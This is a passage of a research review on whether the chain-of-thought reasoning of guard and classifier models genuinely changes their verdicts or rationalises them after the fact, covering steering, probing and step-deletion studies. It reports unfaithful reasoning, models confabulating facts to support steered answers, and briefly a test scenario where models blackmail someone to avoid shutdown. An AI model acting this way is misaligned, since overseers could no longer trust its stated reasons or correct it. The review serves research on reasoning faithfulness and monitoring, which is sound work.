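The left side is the change in accuracy, so a chain is worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by more than a small margin. If direct verdicts are right 64% of the time, the margin is 4 points. Separate rewards for good reasoning and for matching effort to difficulty complicate this, but the comparison with the direct verdict had the intended effect. Without it, the model soon reasoned about nearly every policy, whereas AdaGuard, which used both the comparison and a second model to grade the quality of the reasoning, reasoned about 37% of policies and reached about the same F1.

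By the end of training, the version built on Gemma4-E4B used reasoning to correct about 23% of the verdicts it selected for reasoning, and spoiled about 17%. For the version built on Nemotron-Nano-4B, the figures were about 20% and 18%. Corrected verdicts outnumbered spoiled ones at almost every point in training.

These percentages are shares of all the verdicts with a chain, so they correspond to (1 − a)c and a·d, and the rates c and d are higher. For the Gemma version, the accuracy of the direct verdicts in these cases, a, must be between 17% and 77%, because every new error requires a right direct verdict and every correction requires a wrong one. So c was at least 28% and d at least 22%, which means that reasoning spoiled more than a fifth of the right direct verdicts in the cases the model selected for reasoning.

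The Gemma version reasoned about roughly half of the policies, so its chains changed about 20% of all verdicts, four times the 5% in the worked example above. The net gain across all policies was only about 3 points for the Gemma version and just under 1 point for the Nemotron version.

Most of this is not visible in average scores. Across all the tests, the Gemma version had an F1 of 89.3 with reasoning off and 89.7 with reasoning on for every policy. But reasoning raised F1 from 87.3 to 91.7 on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look dangerous, and lowered it from 92.9 to 89.6 on SorryBench.

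The benefit of reasoning came from hard policies. The Gemma version's F1 on easy policies stayed between about 85 and 90 in every mode and at every stage of training. On hard policies, turning reasoning on added 7 to 9 points even before reinforcement learning, and it raised the fully trained Nemotron version's F1 from 21.8 to 44.9.

The counts are limited evidence about guards in general. AdaGuard reasoned only on inputs it predicted would be difficult, so its direct verdicts were probably less certain than on routine traffic, where reasoning would change fewer verdicts in either direction. Language models also produced the reference labels. The developers had a person check a sample, but some of the corrections and new errors may be mistakes in the labels.

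### The noise floor

Some verdicts would change even if the chain had no effect, because a guard that samples its answers can give two different direct verdicts on the same input. The noise floor is the share of inputs on which two independent direct verdicts disagree. An overturn rate at or below the noise floor is no evidence that reasoning changed anything.

Noise alone would produce about as many apparent corrections as new errors, because a wrong draw followed by a right one is as likely as the reverse. The 6-point gap for AdaGuard's Gemma version is hard to explain this way, but noise could account for much of the 17% on each side that cancels out. The 2-point gap for the Nemotron version is weaker evidence of a real improvement.

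Kazemi Rad and colleagues drew one direct verdict per case, so their data do not give the noise floor, but their sampling settings limit it. They sampled at a temperature of 0.3 and kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. With two labels, and with temperature applied before the cutoff as usual, two draws can differ only if the likelier label had a probability below about 0.66 before either step. At 0.60, they would differ about a third of the time. Such near-ties should be rare in ordinary traffic but fairly common among cases that a model marks as difficult. Resampling the direct verdict would show how common they were.

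*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared the majority verdicts of five commercial and open models that judged 100 moral scenarios three times with thinking off and three times with it on. Thinking changed 1% of verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5-397B. Within a single setting, the three repeats disagreed on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode.

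The changes of 1% are well within that range, and even 9% is not far above it. The comparison is rough because a majority of three varies less than a single answer. Average reasoning length also ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen, so Claude's verdicts may have been stable only because it barely used its thinking mode.

Each model also named the ethical theory behind its judgement, and thinking changed that label in 9–19% of scenarios. Madur concludes that reasoning changes the stated rationale more often than the verdict. But the label also varied between repeats in 4 to 22 scenarios, so noise could explain much of this difference. The scenarios have no agreed right answers, so the study cannot distinguish corrections from new errors.

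### Where thinking made moderation worse

Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, ran two models with thinking off and on, and found that thinking mostly lowered moderation scores. Their benchmark has two tasks. In one, a model must list every violation in a post, such as a racist remark that is also a personal insult. In the other, it must apply house rules that differ between settings. For example, insults are banned in shopping reviews, but most are allowed in an esports chat.

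| Score | DeepSeek-v3.1, off → on | GLM-4.5, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| F1 over all violations | 0.83 → 0.68 | 0.83 → 0.78 |
| F1 averaged over violation types | 0.57 → 0.47 | 0.58 → 0.52 |
| Share of harmless posts passed | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.96 → 0.92 |
| Share of a post's violations found | 0.86 → 0.63 | 0.85 → 0.79 |
| F1 on changing house rules | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.57 → 0.55 |

Nine of the ten scores fell with thinking. DeepSeek's share of violations found fell by 23 points, so at least 23% of all violations must have been caught without thinking but missed with it, and more if thinking also caught new ones. DeepSeek also took seven times as long. Dong and colleagues suspect that open-ended reasoning leads a model away from the literal rules.

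The labelling method may exaggerate DeepSeek's losses. DeepSeek-v3.1 was one of three models that labelled the posts, with people settling the cases where all three disagreed. If it labelled posts with thinking off, its direct answers had an advantage over its answers after thinking. GLM-4.5 did not label the posts, so its losses are better evidence that thinking can make answers worse, though its scores fell less on most measures.

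Reasoning improved DeepSeek's results only on the house rules, where a model has to apply instructions it has not seen before. It also helped AdaGuard on unfamiliar policies, raising the Gemma version's F1 from 86.6 to 88.2, but GLM lost 2 points on the same kind of task. Dong and colleagues report only net scores, so GLM's small loss could be the result of many corrections and slightly more new errors.

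More reasoning also lowered another guard's score in AdaGuard's tests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored an overall F1 of 90.5 at its low reasoning setting, 90.0 at medium and 82.0 at high, while its output grew from about 200 tokens to 1,600. So some reasoning may help a guard, but much longer reasoning may make it worse.

The results are more favourable to reasoning when models judge the quality of other models' answers. On a multilingual test of this task, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reports an average score of 84.45 with thinking and 75.57 without. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) suggests why results vary. In its case analysis, reasoning helped when a judge had to check intermediate steps, made little difference when surface cues were enough, and did harm when it brought in irrelevant considerations. Reasoning may therefore help more when a model has to apply a policy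 with exceptions than when a post contains an obvious slur, because there is more to check.

### A full count on science questions

*Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports all four outcomes for two models whose thinking mode users can switch off. The models answered 6,828 multiple-choice science questions. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Corrected | Spoiled | Right both times | Wrong both times | c | d |
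|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.91% | 1.05% | 85.31% | 2.72% | 80% | 1.2% |
| Hunyuan-7B | 20.45% | 7.50% | 62.60% | 9.45% | 68% | 10.7% |

Thinking raised Hunyuan's accuracy by 13 points, compared with 10 for the other model, but it was about nine times as likely to spoil a right answer in Hunyuan. Hunyuan's larger gain came from starting with lower accuracy, which left more wrong answers to correct. An operator who cares about particular errors, such as newly blocked harmless prompts, would need to know d as well as the net gain.

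The gain depended on what else was in the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues added two misleading statements to each question, thinking improved Qwen's accuracy by only 2 points and lowered Hunyuan's by 1. They counted the four outcomes only for questions without added text, so it is unclear whether the misleading statements reduced corrections, added new errors or did both. Guards face similarly misleading text when a user surrounds a harmful request with false context.

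Counts like these also depend on how researchers obtain the direct answer. Qwen3 models often reason in the visible answer when thinking is off, and any mistake they fix there doesn't count as a correction. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. The researchers either asked for the final answer alone or forced it by writing the opening of the answer themselves and stopping the model after at most 16 more tokens.

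On competition mathematics, Qwen4-Max scored 2.7 points higher with a chain of thought than when asked for the answer alone, and 16.0 points higher than when forced to give only the answer. It had replied at length to 79% of the requests for the answer alone. A firmer instruction made long replies less common, but 29 smaller models still gave them a third of the time when Ariel and colleagues told them not to show any working under any circumstances.

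A researcher who uses requested answers will therefore miss some of the corrections that reasoning makes. One who uses forced answers may count too many, since some of the mistakes in those answers come from the interruption. AdaGuard's trained no-reasoning mode, which outputs only verdicts, avoids both problems fairly well.

### Tests for genuine revision

A researcher would need four results to show that a guard's reasoning revises its verdicts and does so for the reasons it states. Each result rules out a different explanation.

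| Result | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| The overturn rate is above the noise floor | The verdicts differ only because of sampling |
| Corrections outnumber new errors | Chains change verdicts without improving them |
| The verdict reverts when the decisive step is gone | The stated reason had no part in the change |
| The guard recovers after its chain opens with a wrong verdict | Chains only defend the verdict they start from |

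Only the changed verdicts matter when comparing corrections with new errors. If the two were equally likely, 50 changes would split 33 to 17 or more unevenly only about 3% of the time. A 28 to 22 split would be no evidence of improvement. AdaGuard's developers have measured corrections and new errors, but the evidence on removing reasoning steps and on recovery comes mainly from other kinds of task.

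### Removing the decisive step

The guard model in the earlier example first gives the verdict "harmful" to a question about taking out the guards in mission three. It then writes in its chain of thought that the question is about a video game, and changes its verdict to "unharmful". If that statement caused the change, removing it should return the verdict to "harmful".

Deleting the whole chain is the crudest version of this test. When Cox and colleagues replaced chains with dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. They take this as evidence that most answers do not depend on the chain. But at a rate of up to 20%, the chain may still revise many answers, and for Gemma 2 9B on questions about sports the rate was 52%. The test also cannot identify which step mattered.

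Deleting a single step has a different problem, because a model can recover the answer from the steps that remain. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) attributes its negative results from this method to that redundancy. If the sentence about the video game is deleted, the guard may also write it again.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, dealt with this by deleting a sentence, letting the model continue, and repeating the deletion whenever the same idea came back. They then compared the decisions in runs where the idea did not return with those in runs that contained it. They applied the method to four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down.

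Sentences about self-preservation, such as one saying that the model's survival comes first, stopped reappearing after about one to four deletions, and removing them hardly affected the decision. Macar and colleagues conclude that these sentences are closer to post-hoc rationalisations than to causes of the decision. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. A simpler test, which let a deleted idea return later in the chain, had showed little difference between the types of sentence.

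Macar and colleagues also studied a task closer to classification, in which Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job applicant. They chose prompts on which its answer varied, and measured how the chance of an interview changed after each kind of sentence. Sentences calling the applicant overqualified were among those that most strongly favoured rejection. This is good evidence that individual steps can affect a yes-or-no verdict. But they did not record the model's verdict without a chain of thought, so the study does not show that those steps changed it.

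*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter model chains for 150 commonsense questions. Accuracy was 82% with normal chains but 10% when the answer stated at the end contradicted the steps. The model followed the wrong closing answer 76% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so 66% of the time. If a guard's chain closes with "so this is unharmful", a tester must delete that sentence along with the note about the game, or the guard may just copy that verdict.

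The decisive step can also be hard to find by reading. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions, but the reasoning in those pairs was about 96% as similar as in pairs with the same answer. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed with its answer. Researchers should therefore try removing several candidate steps, not just the one that looks most important.

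If the verdict reverts when a step is removed, that is good evidence that the step mattered, provided that removing an irrelevant sentence does not have the same effect. An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret, because the model may not need the missing step. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of evaluating a logical expression, where a strong model reaches the right answer when it resumes from any step. A guard could similarly reach "unharmful" another way, for instance from the fact that the question names no real people.

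### Recovering from a wrong start

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested whether nine open-weight models could recover from mistakes planted in their reasoning on mathematics, science and logic problems. They cut each model's own correct chain at five points, added a faulty step, a false fact or irrelevant text, and sampled eight continuations. The models still usually reached the right answer, though less reliably when the mistake came early.

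Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted entire wrong solutions, each ending in a wrong answer, into the reasoning of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy fell sharply. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised it considerably, but it remained far below what the models achieved when they started from scratch.

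The models in these two studies did not write the planted mistakes. In a blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences barely changed decisions, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated in context had large effects. Models may therefore dismiss a planted mistake more readily than one of their own.

*SteadyThought* (2026) tested how often models recover from their own mistakes. It selected problems on which a model's first line of thought was wrong, fixed that text as the opening of the chain, and let the model continue. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reached the right answer 13.2% of the time and Qwen3-8B 23.5%. After further training designed to reduce needless switching between ideas, these rates rose to 20.3% and 26.6%. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found a similar effect without fixing the opening text. When the first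 step pointed to a wrong answer, final accuracy was 40% lower on average, and the drop was large even on easier questions.

Much of the difference between these results probably comes from the choice of problems. von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, while *SteadyThought* used problems that the model had got wrong unaided. Recovery rates in *SteadyThought* may therefore be low partly because some problems were too hard for the model from any starting point.

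The choice of inputs matters even more for a guard. Suppose it correctly answers "unharmful" without a chain, and a researcher then plants "this request is harmful" at the start of its chain. If the guard still answers "unharmful", it may have reasoned its way out of the mistake, or it may have ignored the chain and kept its initial verdict, as we would expect if its reasoning were post-hoc.

The informative inputs are those the guard misclassifies when it answers without a chain of thought. The researcher would open the chain with that wrong verdict and count how often the guard still ends with the right label. The researcher should also run the same inputs with the right verdict at the start, because a guard with only two labels can reach the right one by chance. If the guard usually ends with whichever verdict opened the chain, its reasoning serves to justify that verdict. If it usually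 reaches the right label from either opening, its reasoning can correct a wrong verdict already stated in the chain.

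## Whether the initial verdict shapes the written reasoning

In Na's account of post-hoc reasoning, a guard's own initial verdict acts like a verdict planted at the start of its chain, without anyone writing it down. Na has the model draw its chain, r, from

P(r | x, ŷ0)

where x is the input and ŷ0 is the initial verdict. On this account, the initial verdict is a cause of what the chain contains. Na did not test this, since neither resampling the chain nor reading activations with a probe changes the initial verdict.

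Other researchers have tested this more directly by altering which answer a model leans towards and examining what it then writes. The models often produced reasoning that supported the new answer, sometimes with invented facts. This is good evidence that something present before the chain of thought can shape it, but weaker evidence that the initial verdict does, because in the most detailed experiments the researchers kept altering the model's activations while it wrote.

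### What the formula claims

By Na's definition, the input fixes a given model's initial verdict, so conditioning on both is the same as conditioning on the input alone:

P(r | x, ŷ0) = P(r | x)

As a statement about probabilities, then, Na's formula adds nothing. It has content only as a claim about what would happen if somebody changed the initial verdict and left the input alone. In the notation of causal inference, do(...) marks a variable that an experimenter sets from outside, and the claim is that

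P(r | x, do(ŷ0 = harmful)) ≠ P(r | x, do(ŷ0 = unharmful))

Suppose a user asks how to shoot a wedding at dusk without the guests noticing. A guard model's initial verdict is "unharmful", and it writes that the user is a photographer who wants candid pictures. A researcher then switches the initial verdict to "harmful" without changing the prompt. If the model now wrote that the user was planning an armed attack, the initial verdict would be shaping its reasoning. If it still wrote about candid pictures, the reasoning would depend on the prompt alone.

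Agreement rates cannot show whether the initial verdict shapes the written reasoning. Even if it had no influence, the initial and final verdicts could match 95% of the time because the same words in the prompt would lead to both. In that case, changing the initial verdict would not change the final one.

Researchers cannot set ŷ0 directly, because it summarises the model's output probabilities and is not a part of the network, so they have used substitutes. Some researchers reverse a question, so that the right answer changes while any general tendency to answer "yes" stays the same. Others steer the model by adding a chosen direction to its activations.

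### Answering yes to a question and to its reverse

Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a prompt can bias a model's answer without the model mentioning the bias in its chain of thought. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin added hints that favoured one option of a multiple-choice question, and some models justified the hinted option without acknowledging the hint. Probes on the models' activations from before the chain predicted this behaviour as well as a language model did after reading the whole chain.

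Those experiments used planted biases, but Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for biases that nobody had planted. They built 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", covering 29 sets of facts such as film release dates, book lengths and town latitudes. In every pair, the right answer is "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. The researchers chose fairly obscure subjects to make the questions hard, and used a language model to remove ambiguous questions.

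Each model answered every question ten times with a chain of thought. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions with the same wording and subject, such as films "released later than" others, the model's share of "yes" answers was at least 5 points away from the correct 50%.
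- The question it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against that bias.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking limited to 1,024 tokens | 0.04% |

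These models date from 2024 and 2025 and their developers have since replaced them, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. Even then, models trained to reason at length mostly had low rates. Claude's rate with thinking on was very low partly because it declined to answer some questions. With the 1,024-token limit, it answered "unknown" at least once on 27.1% of questions. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, that share fell to 6.5%, and the rate of unfaithful pairs rose to 0.25% because the model now sometimes invented grounds for an answer.

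One pair of questions was about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their latitudes and correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200, often on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each chain of thought looks reasonable on its own, but the model applied a different standard to each question.

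Ambiguity could explain many of the lower rates. One of the researchers checked 300 pairs that had passed the filter and judged 2% of them ambiguous. Nine of the 16 rates that Arcuschin and colleagues report, including some not shown here, are below 2%. Ambiguity is much less likely to explain the result for GPT-4o-mini. It still had a rate of 9.06% on a new set of places chosen to make comparisons of latitude and longitude more natural, and 12.81% when it could answer "N/A".

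### Whether varying recall explains the contradictions

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge a rival explanation, that changing the order of the names may change which facts the model recalls, and that these facts may then determine the answer. In that case the written reasoning would lead to the answer, though from unreliable premises, and there would be no initial verdict for it to justify.

Their main reply is that some models recalled the same facts for both questions and changed only the argument. Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, this happened in a median of 18% of pairs. But in a median of 52%, the model changed only its facts, so the rival explanation remains possible for about half of the evidence. A language model sorted the pairs into these categories, and it agreed only moderately with other judgements.

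A case with two Indian films shows how hard it is to separate the explanations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could give the release year of *Taal* (1999) but not of *Puratchikkaaran*. When asked directly for the second film's date with thinking on, it gave answers from 1987 to 2013. It answered "yes" in 25 of 25 attempts when asked whether *Taal* was the later film, and in 23 of 25 when asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* was. It therefore put the unknown date before 1999 for the first question and usually after 1999 for the second.

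If the model recalled dates at random, they would not fit its answers so reliably. A leaning towards "yes" could explain the fit, but so could the wording of the question. "Was *Puratchikkaaran* released later than *Taal*?" may itself suggest a late date, which would then determine the answer. Reversing a question changes both its wording and its right answer, so this test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

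Arcuschin and colleagues also fitted probes to Llama-3.3-70B to predict how often it would answer "yes" to each type of question. The best probe used activations from the prompt, before any reasoning, and explained about 67% of the variation on question types left out of its training data. That figure is somewhat inflated because it is the best result from many layers and positions, but it shows that much of the bias is predictable before the model writes out any facts. The researchers suggest steering the model along the probes' directions as the next step, which would test whether the early signal has any effect.

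### Shorter and more one-sided chains

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked whether a stronger first belief produces a more partial chain. Confirmation bias is the human tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and took each model's probabilities without a chain as its first belief. They measured the strength of that belief by normalised entropy:

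H = −(1 / log n) · Σ p_i log p_i

Here n is the number of options and p_i is the probability of option i. H is 1 if every option is equally likely and 0 if one option has probability 1. With two options, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give an H of 0.29.

When Mistral-7B had a strong belief about a commonsense question, its chains of thought were shorter. They concentrated on the option they supported, said less about why the other options were wrong, and more often ended at the model's original answer. Confirmation bias would produce this pattern, but so would a sensible response to easy questions. Someone asked what an umbrella is for needs only a short explanation and has no reason to discuss the alternatives. The researchers also averaged over groups of similar questions before calculating correlations, which removes noise and makes the relationships look stronger than they are for single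 questions.

Their best experiment gave one model a chain of thought written by another. They selected questions on which the chain supported a different answer from the first model's initial verdict, then counted how often that model adopted the chain's answer.

| Questions | Model that wrote the chain | Model that answered | Strong first belief | Weak first belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 50% | 78% |
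| Commonsense | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 51% | 83% |
| Social situations | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 42% | 57% |
| Social situations | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 38% | 70% |

The models followed a contrary chain less often when their own belief was strong. This is desirable if strong beliefs are usually right, and the comparison does not separate good chains from bad ones. It also concerns how a model uses a finished chain, P(y | x, r). The correlations are Wan and colleagues' only evidence for Na's claim about how the initial verdict affects the writing of the chain.

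### Steering the answer from inside the model

Cox and colleagues tried to change the leaning itself. They used five instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Each model answered yes-or-no questions on four tasks:

- whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone
- whether a conclusion follows from a few statements about order, such as the positions of three books on a shelf
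- whether an action is socially acceptable
- whether a sentence about sport is plausible

The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the activations at that final colon for 500 training questions per task. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

The researchers used the resulting direction, w, as a probe, scoring each new question by how closely its activations pointed along w. They measured the probe's success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. The table gives the AUC range across the five models and the results of two tests on chains that had led to right answers. In one test, the researchers replaced the chain with dots. In the other, GPT-5 made small edits to the model's own chain so that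 it implied the opposite answer without stating it.

| Task | Probe AUC before the chain | Answers changed, chain removed | Answers changed, misleading chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social norms | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, the task on which chains helped most overall. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy, for example, rose from 65.4% without a chain to 89.6% with one. This fits the idea that the models worked out those answers while writing the chain.

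On anachronism questions, the models rarely needed their chain of thought to reach an answer, but they usually changed that answer when the chain was misleading. Cox and colleagues conclude that a model can form an answer early and still abandon it. If the same holds for a guard model, an early verdict would do little to stop bad reasoning from changing the outcome.

A low rate of change in the removal test doesn't prove that a model never needs its chain. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 83.2% on logical deduction with a chain and 72.4% when the researchers asked for the answer alone, so at least 13% of its right answers must have depended on the chain. Yet none of the 50 answers in the removal test changed when dots replaced the chain. However, the two prompts differed because the removal test kept the reasoning in its worked examples, which may have helped the model.

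To test for a causal effect, the researchers added the direction to the activations at one layer:

x̃ = x + α·w

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". The experiment used questions that the model had answered correctly and raised the steering strength in steps of 2, up to 20. The control was an equally strong push in a random direction at right angles to w. If any strong disturbance makes a model guess, the control should change up to half of the answers, and it often came close to that level. Steering along w changed more answers than the control for every model and task. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, whose answers mostly stayed the same under the random pushes.

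### What the steered models wrote

A second language model, GPT-5-mini, classified the chains of thought that ended in a steered wrong answer. In a sample of 200, it judged that 47 had false premises and a conclusion that followed from them (confabulation), 40 had true premises and a conclusion that did not follow (non-entailment), and 108 had both faults. It classed the remaining five as sound, which must be a mistake, since their answers were wrong. When it classified the sample again, it gave 81.5% of the chains the same label.

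One confabulated chain concerned a golf tournament in which Mel finished above Ada. When pushed towards "yes" on the statement that Ada came first, Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote that Ada had finished above Mel, and the rest of its argument followed from this false claim. In a case of non-entailment, Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

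Cox and colleagues consider two alternative explanations for these results, in which no early answer drives the reasoning. The first is that steering merely damaged the model. The control and the coherence of the confabulated chains count against this, although more than half of the sampled chains were not coherent. The second is that steering changed the content of the chain, which then produced the answer. They reply that in non-entailment cases the answer changed even though the written premises did not support the new answer.

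However, they also steered the model while it wrote the final answer. That could produce non-entailment directly, because the model could write a normal chain and then be pushed towards the wrong answer. We would expect confabulation if steering altered the content of the chain. On anachronisms, the steering direction was closest to words such as "impossible". A model that keeps receiving a signal for "impossible" as it writes may well state false premises that make the sentence look impossible, whatever its initial verdict. Both kinds of chain can therefore be explained without the initial verdict.

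The researchers acknowledge the problem with the answer tokens and take no position on whether their steering changed an early commitment. They suggest stopping the steering before the final answer. Steering only at the colon, before the first word of the chain, would match Na's claim more closely. If the chain still changed, the cause would have to be something in place before the model began to write.

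*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* locates such a cause more exactly. In tests of models from three families on multiple-choice questions, it found a direction that encodes the model's assessment of whether an option is correct. The direction appears before the chain of thought, in the last few tokens of each option and the delimiter after it. Steering with it led models to confabulate support for the chosen option. The paper found less post-hoc reasoning on questions that need step-by-step mathematics, which is consistent with the weak probes on logical deduction.

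These positive results mean more because steering along a direction that a probe can read does not always work. In *ChainSearch* (2026), linear probes distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning on an arithmetic task that allows backtracking, but steering along the probes' directions did not consistently improve accuracy. Raising accuracy is harder than changing an answer, so this doesn't contradict the positive results. It does show that a probe can succeed without its direction having a reliable causal effect.

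Without steering, models can also reach conclusions that do not follow from their written steps. Arcuschin and colleagues found examples in correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that a careful examination ruled out every n from 2 upwards. In a separate conversation, the same model judged that step invalid. The written argument cannot have established the answer, which may have come from an early belief or a guess along the way.

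### Decisions to use a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, steered two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. This is close to a classifier's task, because the model writes a chain of thought before choosing between two outcomes. The study used two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, which both include requests that the available tools cannot fulfil.

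Probes on activations from before the chain of thought predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. Their accuracy dipped about 5% of the way into the chain and recovered by the end. The predictions from before the chain matched those at the end more than 80% of the time. Like other probes, these may have detected features of the request rather than a decision.

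The steering direction was again the difference between two averages, one over cases where the model called a tool and one over cases where it did not. The researchers report that 7–79% of decisions changed, depending on the model and benchmark. The table shows results at the strongest setting, with 100 cases for each direction.

| Model, benchmark and mode | Changed when steered towards a call | Changed when steered away from a call |
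|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, reasoning on | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, reasoning off | 29% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, reasoning on | 53% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, reasoning off | 27% | 20% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call, reasoning on | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL, reasoning on | 79% | 58% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect was specific. But like Cox and colleagues, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered throughout both the chain and the answer, so their experiment has the same gap.

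Turning on reasoning did not help Qwen3-4B recover from steering, and in three of the four comparisons it about doubled the number of changed decisions. This is weak evidence that steering acts partly through the chain of thought, since reasoning should have made no difference if steering only pushed the final decision. However, a longer output also gives steering more tokens on which to act.

In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool available could set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it could not play music. When steered towards a tool call, it again noted the tool's limitation, then reasoned that the right action was to set the volume to 100.

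Two language models compared the steered and unsteered responses and sorted the differences into six categories. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on 58 cases in which steering had produced a tool call. They classed 53 of these as confabulated support, meaning the model had invented facts, settings or user wishes. The figure is high partly because of the test's design, since a model that calls a tool when the request lacks required information has to make that information up.

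Steering the models away from a tool call produced little confabulation. More often, the reasoning became long and hesitant or changed direction partway. Given a request to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B normally called the search tool at once. With steering, its reasoning was nearly three times as long, treated the lack of a named state as a problem, and led to a request for more details. This chain contains no false statement but gives too much weight to a minor doubt, which a reviewer would find harder to notice than an invented fact.

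### How a test can change what it measures

Tests that alter a chain assume that the model uses the altered chain in the same way as it would have used the original. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, found that this assumption can fail when GPT-OSS-20B adds two three-digit numbers. Its usual chain for 111 + 435 adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546.

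In 256 arithmetic chains, researchers changed a digit in one step and recorded the model's next result. If the model uses the written steps, it should follow the changed number, so that replacing "511 + 30" with "611 + 30" leads it to write 641. On average across five steps, it followed the change only 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it gave the original number about half the time. By the usual interpretation, the model did not use much of the written chain to reach its answer.

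The researchers suspected that the model had detected the error and reacted to it. A transformer's attention pattern determines how much information each token takes from each earlier one. The researchers recorded this pattern at the step that adds the tens in chains with no error, then forced the model to use it at the same step in the altered chains.

| Attention pattern | Model followed the altered number |
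|---|---|
| Free to adapt | 21.1% |
| Fixed to a pattern from other altered chains | 14.7% |
| Fixed to a pattern from ordinary chains | 73.3% |

With its attention fixed to the ordinary pattern, the model relied on the altered number most of the time. Fixing the attention also interferes with the model, but the middle row shows that this alone does not produce the effect. The model seems to use the step unless the number is suspicious, in which case it looks elsewhere. If so, a test that plants a visible error would understate how much the model normally depends on its chain of thought.

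This may also explain why the models in Cox and colleagues' study so often followed misleading chains. GPT-5 had edited those chains to be consistent, so they contained no obvious error to trigger the same reaction. How much a model appears to depend on its chain can therefore vary with how well the researcher hides the change.

Kang and colleagues also let the model continue freely after the error and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand. The model openly corrected the mistake in 73.3% of them and carried it through to a wrong total in 3.3%. In another 13.3%, it reasoned from the error but gave the right total. In the remaining 10%, it added a step that made the error harmless. For example, one chain had split 175 incorrectly, starting with 500, and the model continued "252 + 500 − 325".

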